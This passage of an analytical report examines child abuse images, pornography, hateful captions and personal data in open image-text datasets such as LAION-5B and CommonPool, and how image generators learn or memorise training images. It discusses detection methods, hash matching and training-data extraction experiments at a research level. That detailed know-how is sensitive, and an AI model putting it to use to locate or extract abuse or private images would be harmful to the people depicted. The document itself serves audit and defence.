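Stanford's catalogue lists seven changes to the report's record, made on five days between 21 December 2023, the day after publication, and 23 April 2024. The two numbers differ by only six, so they look like the same count before and after a correction. The uncorrected count may have included some hash matches that the Canadian Centre hadn't validated. Nobody seems to have explained the difference publicly. LAION still used 1,008 in August 2024, four months after the last change, and 1,008 is the safest figure to quote for confirmed images.

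Of the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B, about 0.55 per million were suspected child abuse images and 0.17 per million were validated ones, compared with at most two per million in Amazon's training data. The LAION-5B figures count entries, so an image that appears eight times counts eight times.

Only the figure of 1,008 images is a firm minimum, because some of the other suspected images may be harmless or show adults. Thiel still called the material his team detected "a significant undercount", for several reasons.

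About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If abuse images were equally common behind dead and working links, the totals would be about 1,440 validated and 4,600 suspected images. The true figures could be higher, since sites and hotlines try to remove abuse images, which should make links to them go dead sooner than others.

The rates are also calculated as if the 5.8 billion entries outside the 32 million were almost clean. Those entries looked less suspicious, but there are 180 times as many. One missed abuse image in every 5 million would add about 1,160 images, more than the validated count.

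The hash lists were also incomplete, and the classifier compensated for this only when it gave an image a high score. When asked how much larger the problem might be, Thiel said at least 30%, and his "gut feeling" was two to five times what the team had found. That would be about 6,500 to 16,000 images if he meant the suspected ones, or 2,000 to 5,000 if he meant the validated ones. He also pointed to many intimate pictures, probably published without consent, in which nobody can tell whether the person was an adult.

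#### Why known images were still online

Many of the images came from large social media platforms, blogging services and mainstream adult sites, some of which already scanned for known CSAM. According to Thiel, platforms usually check a picture only when somebody uploads it, so a picture stays up if it was posted before the platform began scanning or before a hotline added its hash to the list. A crawl that reaches back ten years collects both kinds. Thiel suggested that platforms rescan what they already host, which would also clean future crawls.

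### Withdrawing the dataset

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. It planned to restore them in the second half of January but did not do so until 30 August 2024. In its announcement of the repaired dataset, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the responsible organisation first, so that it can act before the news attracts attackers.

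The complaint is fair about LAION's own downloads. But Stanford reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, which could try to get the pictures themselves removed. Earlier notice to LAION would not have removed the copies that other people already held. LAION's slow reply to the 2022 report also doesn't suggest it would have found the other links by itself.

If LAION had deleted only the few thousand bad links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the dataset and obtained a list of addresses of abuse images, because hosting sites keep a record of every change. Thiel had started the project hoping to just remove the links, but concluded that the dataset would need a much more drastic revision.

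LAION solved this by removing tens of millions of other entries along with the far smaller number of illegal links, so the list of deletions doesn't show which links are illegal.

### Matching against partners' lists

LAION could search for known abuse images without opening any links. In early 2023 it had computed exact hashes of the pictures in LAION-5B so that users could detect if someone had replaced the picture at a link to corrupt a model's training. It now compared these with hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the Canadian Centre and Thiel. Because LAION's hashes were from early 2023, the search also covered pictures that had since gone offline.

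| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The number of links found depended heavily on which list was used. A developer who had used only the IWF's hashes would have found 18 of the 2,236 links, under 1%, and could truthfully have said that they had scanned the data against a respected hotline's list. The two hotlines' lists together matched at most 1,147 links. LAION found the rest, at least 1,089, only because Stanford had already searched the same dataset with perceptual hashes and a classifier.

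Exact matching also failed on many of Stanford's findings. At least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied matched nothing in LAION's records. LAION doesn't explain why, but websites may have recompressed or resized pictures between early 2023, when LAION hashed them, and Stanford's search that autumn.

The overlap between the lists can be used to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of the total. The three counts add up to 2,861, so about 620 links must have matched both the Canadian Centre's hashes and Stanford's. The estimated total is 1,129 × 1,714 / 620, or about 3,100, nearly 900 more than LAION matched. This estimate could be too low because the Canadian Centre verified Stanford's findings, so the two lists are not independent. It could be too high if some of Stanford's suspected images were harmless.

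The matches came from every part of the dataset. The English part, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion, contained 788 of the 1,714 matches with Stanford's hashes.

LAION also removed every link that matched a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private information about children, though LAION confirmed only some of them.

### The two versions of Re-LAION-5B

LAION released the repaired dataset as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. Both leave out the 2,236 matched links, but they differ in how they use the detector's NSFW score.

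| | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|
| Also removes | Entries that score above 0.95 and have suspicious words in their text | In addition, the majority of NSFW images, by removing entries that score above 0.45 |
| Entries removed | 65 million (1.1%) | 176 million (3.0%) |
| Legal pornography | Mostly kept | Mostly removed |

Child-protection organisations recommended the words for the first version. LAION chose the 0.95 threshold because nearly all of the matched abuse images scored above 0.99 and, it writes, none scored below 0.95. But in the same announcement, LAION reports that Thiel supplied hashes for 92 images that scored below 0.95. It doesn't reconcile the two statements. Perhaps none of the 92 hashes matched.

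The scores LAION published with its links in 2022 marked almost all of the abuse images found later as pornographic. LAION could have used them to remove these images, but it left filtering to users. Stanford's findings alone would be weak evidence that the scores caught so many, because Thiel deliberately searched among high-scoring entries. The Canadian Centre's hashes are a better test because LAION compared them with the whole dataset, regardless of score.

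For the same reason, the research-safe version protects much better against abuse images that are on no list. If unlisted images score like listed ones, its cut-off of 0.45 removes nearly all of them, whatever their captions. The research version keeps a high-scoring image if its caption contains none of the suspicious words. A developer who doesn't need pornography has little reason to choose the research version.

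#### Cleaning an old copy

People who hold an old copy of LAION-5B can clean it without knowing which links were illegal. They compare its entries with those in Re-LAION-5B and delete any that are missing from the new version. Anyone who downloaded the pictures also has to delete the files for those entries.

Re-LAION-5B probably omits more of LAION-5B than the published removal figures suggest. LAION gives its size as 5,526,641,167 pairs, but subtracting the published 65 or 176 million from the original 5.85 billion leaves about 5.79 or 5.67 billion. LAION's announcement doesn't account for the other 150 to 260 million missing pairs. They may be entries that LAION could not check because it had no hash for them.

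Re-LAION-5B also helps with pictures that change after a dataset's release. A developer who downloads pictures from the links can hash each one, compare the result with LAION's hash from 2023 and discard the picture if the two differ. This protects against somebody buying an abandoned website and putting new pictures at the old addresses, but it also discards harmless pictures that a site has recompressed.

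### Why "cleaned of known links" is weaker than "clean"

LAION describes Re-LAION-5B as "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM". "Known" means known to the IWF and the Canadian Centre by July 2024, plus what Stanford supplied. The term doesn't cover images that hotlines have identified since, altered copies whose exact hashes differ, or images that no hotline has seen. The score filters probably removed many of these, but nobody has measured how many.

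LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links are dead and so lead to nothing illegal. This is reasonable for exact copies that someone could still have opened in 2024. But the bound doesn't cover altered copies, and a dead link doesn't rule out that a developer downloaded the picture in 2022 and trained a model on it.

LAION also subtracts the 1,008 from Thiel's Stanford study from 2,236 and concludes that the other 1,228 links are very likely dead. But that figure included only the images that outside experts had validated, out of 3,226 suspected ones, so some of the 1,228 may have been live but never validated.

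LAION says this result "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of links to suspected CSAM, but the search was too weak to rule out several thousand, because the hotlines' exact hashes found barely half of the 2,236. Stanford had already found more than 3,000 suspected images. Still, nobody has confirmed many thousands, and critics who state such a number as fact are extrapolating.

LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot keep CSAM out of web-scale data, and recommended that anyone building such a dataset obtain hash lists from expert organisations. Kale and colleagues think even specialists would struggle to guarantee complete removal, because detectors make mistakes, the datasets are huge, and reviewing the images harms moderators.

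#### Whether anyone has checked again

Developers use Re-LAION-5B, but no one appears to have published an audit of it for CSAM in the two years since its release. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes one dataset built from it, and Aubin and colleagues relied on the research-safe version for the first filtering step of MONET. The number of images their NSFW detectors later removed doesn't measure how much CSAM LAION's repair missed, because the pool also included images from other sources and the detectors didn't target CSAM.

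LAION could easily do a partial check, because it already has exact hashes of the pictures and could compare them with the hotlines' current lists without downloading anything. A perceptual scan would also find altered copies, but it requires the pictures themselves, and more of the links have stopped working every year. An organisation that kept a full download from 2022 could run this scan, if the law allowed it to keep a collection that probably contains CSAM. Thiel said in 2023 that nobody was quite sure how the law applied to such a collection.

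In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection carried out a more thorough kind of audit on the nudity dataset NudeNet. Using image matching and manual review, it found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to show child abuse or other harm to minors, about one in a thousand. It still didn't search for abuse images it had not seen before. Analysts could not review LAION-5B's 5.5 billion images by hand, but they could review a sample of those with the highest scores.

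Repairing LAION-5B also does not repair other datasets made from the same web archive. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that LAION-5B overlaps substantially with CommonPool, another large image-text dataset. Thiel's team scanned only LAION-5B for its report, so other public datasets may contain child abuse images too, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

### Open and closed datasets

LAION argues that the affair supports its case for open datasets. Outsiders found the problem because they could inspect the data, and they can also inspect the repaired version. They cannot inspect the training data of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Romain Beaumont (2022) had warned in LAION's announcement of the original dataset that dangers in closed datasets "may stay unreported or unnoticed".

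Thiel agrees with LAION that outsiders should be able to examine training data. He said the audit was possible only because the data were open, suspected that other companies' data had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted closed developers' training data to be open to public audit. But he and LAION disagree about whether everyone should be able to download the data. He told 404 Media that the LAION datasets "just need to be scratched" and that sites should stop offering them for download, perhaps keeping copies for research.

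Other critics object to how LAION collected the data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) blames the abuse images on LAION's "indiscriminate data collection practices". Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian Centre's technology director, told 404 Media that reasonable technical precautions had existed for well over a decade but people hadn't taken them.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* criticises LAION for passing responsibility to others. When a person found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators said that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION did not host any. LAION also recommended the dataset for research only, yet companies used it to train commercial image generators with millions of users.

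The timing weakens LAION's argument. Stanford published its audit 21 months after the release of LAION-5B, and Thiel estimated that by then people had probably made thousands of models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Openness helped outsiders find the abuse images, but too late to keep them out of those models. Amazon scanned its private data and removed the matches before training, which protects a model better, but outsiders cannot check how well the scan worked.

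Public datasets are also harder for outsiders to inspect for CSAM than for most other problems. An auditor needs hash lists that the public cannot get and a partner who may lawfully view the matches. Stanford had both, while the volunteers who had worried about LAION's data since 2021 had neither. Closed developers could get most of the benefit of Stanford's audit by giving a few qualified auditors access to their data, without putting billions of links online.

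Dataset builders have little incentive to address child abuse images in their data. Bryce Westlake, who teaches forensic science, told 404 Media that they probably ignore the problem because drawing attention to it would force them to act, and because the public will accept only a dataset with no abuse images, which he considers impossible. LAION disclosed its data and faced a scandal, while companies that kept their data private avoided the same scrutiny. Thiel noticed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but that their makers revealed less about the training data.

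LAION has since tightened access slightly by requiring people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. It strongly advises against industrial use but released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

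## Measuring pornographic, hateful and private material in open datasets

Unlike CSAM, most of this material is legal to view, so researchers can manually check what their software flags. Published rates still range from about 13 per million to more than 6%, largely because auditors count different things.

### Pornography in LAION-400M

LAION-400M, the 2021 predecessor of LAION-5B, contains 413.9 million image-text pairs. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, started with the dataset's public search page, which showed the images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to that of a visitor's query. Harmless words for nationalities, female relatives and sizes returned pornography, including depictions of rape and doctored pictures of celebrities.

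Search results don't show how common pornographic images are in LAION-400M. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW, but 1% would be about 4 million images, enough to fill the results for many queries. The search engine may also have ranked these images higher, because the CLIP model it relied on could have learned to associate a word such as "Latina" with pornography.

The team therefore collected every caption containing one of three words that had brought up pornography. It counted those where the caption or the image's web address contained one of seven strings, such as "porn", "sex" and "hot", and then looked up how LAION had tagged those images.

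| Word in caption | Captions | With one of the seven strings | Tagged "NSFW" | Tagged "UNSURE" | Tagged "UNLIKELY" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 | 2,291 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 | 863 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 | 5,724 | 4,013 |

LAION had tagged only 1,355 of these 25,201 images (5%) as NSFW. It had described the tag as cautious, saying it accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer NSFW images.

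The 5% is not the tag's recall, because many of the 25,201 images may be harmless. If the check matched strings inside longer words, as its description suggests, "hot" also matched "photo" and "hotel", and any picture stored in a folder called "photos" was counted. Birhane and colleagues concede that real filtering needs much more sophisticated methods. LAION's own hand-labelled sample, in which the tag caught 4 of 12 NSFW images, is a better guide, though tiny. Both results suggest that the tag missed most of the pornography.

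In 2022 Google announced Imagen, an image generator trained partly on LAION-400M. Google's researchers cited the audit's findings of pornography, slurs and stereotypes in that dataset, and the company did not release the model to the public. Google has since released other image generators, but outsiders cannot inspect their training data.

### Hateful captions

The 2021 audit also found harmless-looking pictures with obscene or abusive captions. Two years later, two of the audit's authors and several new colleagues measured such captions. The same experiment appears in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* and *Into the LAION's Den* (both Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

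LAION distributes its tables of links in many files. The team sampled 100,000 captions from each file, which gave 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. It scored them with pysentimiento, open-source software trained to detect misogyny and racism. The software gives each text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful content, targeting of specific people, and aggression. The team counted a caption if any score exceeded 0.5.

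| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that counted | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |
| Estimated number in the whole dataset | 1.2 million | 8.0 million |

The papers report that the rate rose by 12%, which compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The central estimates differ by 15%, or about one more such caption in every 2,200 in the larger dataset. The papers also give the same two percentages for the hateful score alone, so it isn't clear how much the other two scores added.

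Sampling error can't explain the difference. The rates in individual files clustered tightly around each dataset's average, and LAION-2B-en had the higher rate at every cut-off the team tried.

#### Whether size is the cause

Size alone cannot raise a rate, because a random tenth of a dataset has about the same rate as the whole. The larger dataset must have taken in worse captions. Birhane and colleagues suggest two reasons: LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web archive, and it relaxed its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28. If the lower threshold was responsible, a developer could build a bigger dataset without raising the rate by keeping the threshold at 0.30. Comparing only the pairs that scored above 0.30 would have helped considerably to distinguish the two explanations. The papers don't report this comparison, although LAION publishes the CLIP score of every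 pair.

Relying on a single classifier is a bigger problem, because the team didn't measure its false positive rate on captions. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.10% of harmless captions in one dataset and 0.15% in the other, that difference would account for the whole increase.

The team's own examples show how this could happen. A joke about ugly trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, and a T-shirt slogan scored 0.559 for being aimed at specific people, so both would count. Captions of violent pornography received some of the highest scores. Part of the measured increase in hate may therefore be an increase in pornography or in captions like the joke and the slogan.

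Birhane and colleagues write that they know of no research on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, and ask others to repeat the count with other software. In an earlier study cited in the 2021 audit, Luccioni and Viviano estimated that 4% to 5% of the text in Common Crawl was hate speech, more than ten times the rate for captions from the same archive. They did not look at captions, so the two rates don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how much a measured rate of hate speech depends on the text and the tool.

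The experiment makes it likely that LAION-2B-en's captions are somewhat worse than LAION-400M's. But it compares only two datasets, which LAION also filtered differently, so it doesn't establish that contamination grows with scale, as a "scaling law" would imply.

Besides counting captions, the first paper tests three CLIP models of the same design, each trained on a different dataset. The team showed each model 597 portraits of volunteers and had it choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, such as "criminal".

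| Training data | "Human being", all portraits | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

The jump from 14% to 77% in the last row is alarming, but one extra hateful caption in every 2,200 is unlikely to be its only cause. Birhane and colleagues also had only one model per dataset, so they couldn't tell how much the result would vary between training runs on the same data.

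#### What an image filter leaves behind

LAION's NSFW detector scores only the image, so the team also checked how often removing flagged images would remove hateful captions with them. In the LAION-2B-en sample, 6.25% of images with an NSFW score of at least 0.5 had a caption with a hateful score above 0.5. Among images with lower NSFW scores, 0.24% did.

Hateful captions were therefore 26 times as common beside images the detector flagged as beside images it did not. Taken with the overall hateful-caption rate of 0.344%, these figures imply that the detector flagged only about 1.7% of the images and that deleting them would remove about 30% of the hateful captions, leaving about 5.5 million in LAION-2B-en. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women beside inoffensive pictures. The correlation between an image's NSFW score and its caption's hateful score was weak,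 at 0.227.

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) reports a similar split in the image-text pairs used for the first stage of training LLaVA. A text classifier, Toxic-BERT, flagged 892 captions as toxic, and two other models, LlavaGuard and Command R+, flagged 7,111 images. The researchers removed 7,531 pairs in total, so only 472 pairs had both a flagged caption and a flagged image. The other 420 toxic captions (47%) were paired with images that the other two models had not flagged. The researchers had not yet asked people to check the results.

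A developer who wants to remove hateful captions has to filter the text as well as the images, or replace the text. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues replaced the text, using four vision-language models to write new captions that range from a few words to long descriptions. A model trained only on these captions is not exposed to the original alt text, but a neutral caption does not remove the racist content of a meme.

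### What CLIP filtering drops and keeps

CommonPool, released in April 2023, contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs, more than twice as many as LAION-5B, and draws on the same web archive. It is part of DataComp, a competition to find the best way to filter a shared pool of data. Before releasing CommonPool, its creators removed images and captions that their NSFW detectors flagged. A standard next step, similar to LAION's main filter, is to keep the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

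In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated that filtering step on a random 12.8 million image-text pairs, which left 3.84 million. They then compared the share of pairs that passed the filter across groups of people and kinds of website.

#### Whose pictures it drops

CommonPool doesn't record who appears in its images, so researchers had to guess this from captions, faces and web addresses. Captions with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Material from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often than material from Western ones. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions overall, which raised English from 36% of the captions to about 57%.

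The team ran Amazon Rekognition on 100,000 images and examined the 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before the filter and by 64% after it. The effect varied with age, and older women and younger men fared worst.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which groups that are already rare in the pool lose a larger share of their images. Their figures for gender and language fit the pattern, but those for race do not. When they sorted faces by similarity to portraits of volunteers who had stated their race, the Black group passed the filter most often, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups, although White faces made up two thirds of the total.

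The result for women also depends on the method. Captions that mention women passed 61% of the time, twice the average, even though women's faces passed less often than men's. That rate may be high mostly because these captions are in English. The team acknowledges that the study can't separate CLIP's treatment of a group from the quality of the captions on the websites where its members appear.

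#### The explicit material it keeps

To look for pornography that the NSFW detectors had missed, the team used a Cloudflare service that sorts websites by subject. The service covered about 400,000 of the pairs, of which 4,104 (1.03%) came from sites in categories the team counted as NSFW, which included violence and extremism as well as pornography. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of these 4,104 pairs (25%), compared with 30% of pairs overall.

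A pair from a pornographic site may still be harmless if, for example, the image is a logo, so the team read the captions. It found 211 sexually explicit captions, and the CLIP filter kept 11 of them. Five explicit captions contained words suggesting that the people shown were minors, and the team chose not to open those images.

CLIP filtering removed 95% of the explicit captions, compared with 70% of all pairs. This was probably a side effect, because the filter drops captions that describe their images badly, including alt text that pornographic sites fill with search keywords.

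The team scaled its counts up to the whole pool, but its margins of error are too narrow. It estimates with 95% confidence that CommonPool contains 6.3 to 7.2 million explicit captions, but finding 211 in a sample of 400,000 implies a range of about 5.8 to 7.7 million. It estimates that 250,000 to 450,000 of these captions pass the CLIP filter, but only 11 in the sample did, which implies a range of about 180,000 to 630,000. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the team sampled websites, and captions from the same site tend to be alike.

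These estimates are also likely to be too low, because the team didn't examine the images and read only English text from sites that Cloudflare classed as NSFW. The study shows that explicit captions got past CommonPool's NSFW detectors, but it can't be used to calculate the detectors' recall, since nobody outside the project knows how many explicit captions the detectors removed.

### Personal data in CommonPool

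*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, by a team that included that study's lead author, examined the same pool for personal data. In April 2025, the team downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million pairs. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. By then, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times.

The team used software to read text inside the images, then searched that text and the captions with Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that looks for names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio often flagged random digits as identity numbers, so people checked its results and counted only what they could confirm.

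An audit of CommonPool found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including children's documents. The audit reports no rate for these. It aimed to establish that they were present, because privacy law can apply to a single passport. The team traced one military document with a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

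#### CVs

CVs were common enough to count:

1. A keyword search of the text inside the images found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded.
2. People removed everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a CV, which left 805.
3. For each of these, they searched for a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn, and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed. This left 168.

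From the 168 CVs matched to people who can be found online, the team estimates that CommonPool contains 136,000 to 200,000 such CVs. This is a conservative minimum. The 805 legible CVs correspond to about 800,000 in the full pool, and many of those may also belong to real people whose profiles are private. The keyword search also missed some CVs, and the team did not have time to check about 14,000 other pairs with CV-related captions.

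Of the 168 CVs, 112 gave a physical address. Some listed a passport or driving licence number, religion, disability or criminal record, and some gave details of other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

#### Faces the blurring missed

CommonPool is supposed to protect people by blurring their faces. Its makers ran a free face detector, SCRFD, on every image and published the position of each face it found. The download software blurs those areas unless the user turns the blurring off.

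The auditors tested SCRFD by running Rekognition on 100,000 random images. Rekognition detected at least one face in 1,445 images where SCRFD detected none. People then looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234.

A rate of 854 in 100,000 corresponds to about 109 million images with a visible face in the full pool of 12.8 billion, and the published range is 100 to 119 million. The pool is so large that even a low miss rate leaves this many. Rekognition found faces in about 19,000 of the 100,000 images, so SCRFD missed the faces in only about 5% of the images showing real people, if nearly all the images that both tools flagged do show real people.

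The estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and images in which SCRFD blurred some faces but not others. However, most of the missed faces were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, which makes them hard to recognise. The privacy risk is greater when the caption or the rest of the image identifies the person. Of the 854 images, 52 included a name, 155 included a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Those 48 correspond to about 6 million images in the full pool.

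#### Hidden data in image files

Neither blurring nor an NSFW detector affects the information that cameras store inside image files, such as the time, the place and the owner's name. CommonPool's download software extracts and saves this information. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. The team examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. At that rate, about 29 million images in the full pool would have exact coordinates. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also included a full name.

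A developer could remove all of this by deleting the hidden data from every file. Detecting CVs and passports is harder because it requires reading the text in every picture.

### When classifiers disagree about a newer dataset

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on two sets of images for training an image generator. One contained 1.5 million real photographs from MONET, which Jasper had already filtered with three NSFW detectors. The other contained 7.9 million AI-generated images from three public collections.

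| Classifier | Flagged in MONET photographs | Flagged in AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.94% | 1.21% |
| ShieldGemma | 1.07% | 1.72% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 1.18% | 2.43% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 3.38% | 12.76% |
| At least one of the four | 6.1% | 15.7% |

Someone could truthfully report that a classifier flagged either 1.2% or 12.8% of the AI-generated images. Citing only the lower figure would make the images seem fairly clean.

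The classifiers also flagged mostly different images. For the MONET photographs, the four classifiers' rates add up to 6.6%, only slightly more than the 6.1% that at least one classifier flagged. At least 92% of the flagged photographs were therefore flagged by only one classifier.

The classifiers disagree partly because they are built to detect different things. LlavaGuard covers nine categories, including weapons, animal cruelty and disasters, while the Stable Diffusion checker checks for NSFW content. Among the AI-generated images that LlavaGuard flagged, weapons and drugs were the largest category at 37.5%, ahead of nudity at 27.9%. The rest of the disagreement must come from mistakes, but nobody labelled the photographs by hand, so we can't tell which classifiers were wrong, and the 6.1% could be mostly harmless pictures.

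Friedrich and colleagues took roughly equal numbers of photographs from MONET's five main sources, but nearly half of the full dataset comes from LAION, so 6.1% isn't an estimate for MONET as a whole either.

None of the 1.5 million photographs has an NSFW score above 0.5 in MONET's own published data. This is weak evidence that they are clean, because Jasper had already used its NSFW detectors to decide which images to delete, and checking a filtered dataset with the same detector won't reveal what that detector missed.

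### What each rate counts

The rates below can't be added together or used to rank the datasets. All of them are far higher than the rate of validated child abuse images in LAION-5B, which is about 0.17 per million (0.000017%). But only three of the rates are based on harmful content that a person confirmed.

| Audit | Dataset | What the rate counts | Confirmed by people | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
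| Birhane and colleagues, 2021 | LAION-400M | Captions containing "Desi", "Nun" or "Latina" where the caption or web address also has one of seven strings | No | 16–34% |
| Birhane and colleagues, 2023 | LAION-400M | Captions that hate-detection software scored above 0.5 | No | 0.298% |
| Birhane and colleagues, 2023 | LAION-2B-en | The same | No | 0.344% |
| Birhane and colleagues, 2023 | LAION-2B-en, images below 0.5 for NSFW | Captions with a hateful score above 0.5 | No | 0.24% |
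| Hong and colleagues, 2024 | CommonPool | Pairs from websites classed as NSFW | No | 1.03% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2024 | CommonPool | Sexually explicit English captions from those websites | Yes | 0.05% |
| *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025 | CommonPool | Images with a human face in which the blurring tool found none | Yes | 0.85% |
| *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025 | CommonPool | CVs matched to a person online | Yes | 0.0013% |
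| Friedrich and colleagues, 2026 | MONET, real photographs | Images flagged by at least one of four safety classifiers | No | 6.1% |

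## What a model learns from the images that remain

An image generator can produce harmful pictures even if few or none of its training images were harmful, so counting what survives a filter doesn't settle what the model can make. Most generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. A harmful picture can result in three ways:

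- The remaining examples teach the model a harmful concept, and it makes new pictures of it.
- The model memorises a particular training image and reproduces it almost exactly.
- The model combines things it saw only in separate, harmless images, an ability known as concept composition.

A better filter for harmful images reduces learning and memorisation, but composition needs no harmful images at all.

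### How many pictures a concept needs

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, an image generator needs before it can imitate them recognisably. Measuring this directly would mean training several models, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. The team estimated that this would cost around $10 million for one well-photographed person.

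"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" used already trained versions of Stable Diffusion to compare people and art styles that appear in the training data different numbers of times. It covered 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles, generated 1,000 pictures for each person or style, and used software to measure how closely they resembled the real ones. The resemblance stays low when there are few training images, then jumps once their number reaches what the paper calls the imitation threshold.

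| Training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art | Modern art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| LAION-5B | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The version published a year later, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), gives an overall range of 200 to 700 images. A celebrity with 364 pictures in LAION-2B-en, a number within that range, appears in only about one image in 6 million.

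The method assumes that everyone is equally easy to learn, which isn't quite true. Politicians probably have a lower threshold than celebrities because about twice as many of their pictures show them alone. The models could hardly imitate one celebrity with 706 pictures, only six of which showed her alone. They seemed to imitate an actress well from only 172 pictures, until the team found another 12,177 under a second spelling of her first name. A developer who filters by words in captions can also miss a spelling and leave in thousands of pictures of a concept that the word list appears to cover.

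LAION matched 788 links in the English part of LAION-5B to Stanford's hashes of suspected abuse images, which is more than any threshold in the table. The comparison is loose because pictures of a celebrity all show the same face and share a name in their captions, while abuse images vary and their captions may have little in common. The training data for Stable Diffusion may also not have included all 788. Still, several hundred images among billions may be enough for a model to learn from.

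### Copies of particular images

A model usually reproduces a particular image only if its training data contains many copies of that image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a search for reproduced training images in the output of an early version of Stable Diffusion. The researchers picked the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training data and generated 500 pictures for each. They found a little over 100 near-copies, or about three for every 10,000 images tried. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images. The researchers searched only for heavily duplicated images, so this result is weak evidence about images that appear once.

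The researchers therefore also tried to extract outliers, the images least like the rest of the training data. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion and 3 of 500 from Google's Imagen, each of which appeared only once in the training data. They also recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in Imagen's training data. They attributed the difference between the two generators to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

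The three outliers prove that a model can memorise a rare image. They don't show that rare images are at greater risk than ordinary ones, because they were not compared with ordinary images that also appeared only once. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* and found that models memorise rare examples later.

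They trained small diffusion models on artificial strings of symbols, with no string repeated, and recorded when each model first reproduced each string. The models reproduced strings made of common parts first. They repeated the test with 10,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 features such as baldness or lipstick. The model also copied faces with common features earlier than faces with unusual ones. In the end, 29% of the pictures it generated were copies.

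This is mildly reassuring about abuse images in a general web crawl, because they are rare there and a model would tend to copy them late, if at all. Duplication also seems modest. In the part of LAION-5B with available counts, the most repeated abuse image appeared eight times, far below 100, though altered copies would add to that. But the 2026 models were small, and they began to copy only after the point where developers are usually advised to stop training. Removing duplicates also doesn't prevent copying, since the models copied strings even though every string was unique. Before they copied whole strings, they overproduced common fragments of them, so a check for complete copies can miss the early stages of copying.

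Newer generators may memorise less. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports a test of Stable Diffusion 3 on 500 prompts collected because earlier versions responded to them with copies of training images. Only 39 produced a picture close to a training image. The test covers only images that the older models had memorised, and Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorised others.

### Combining harmless pictures

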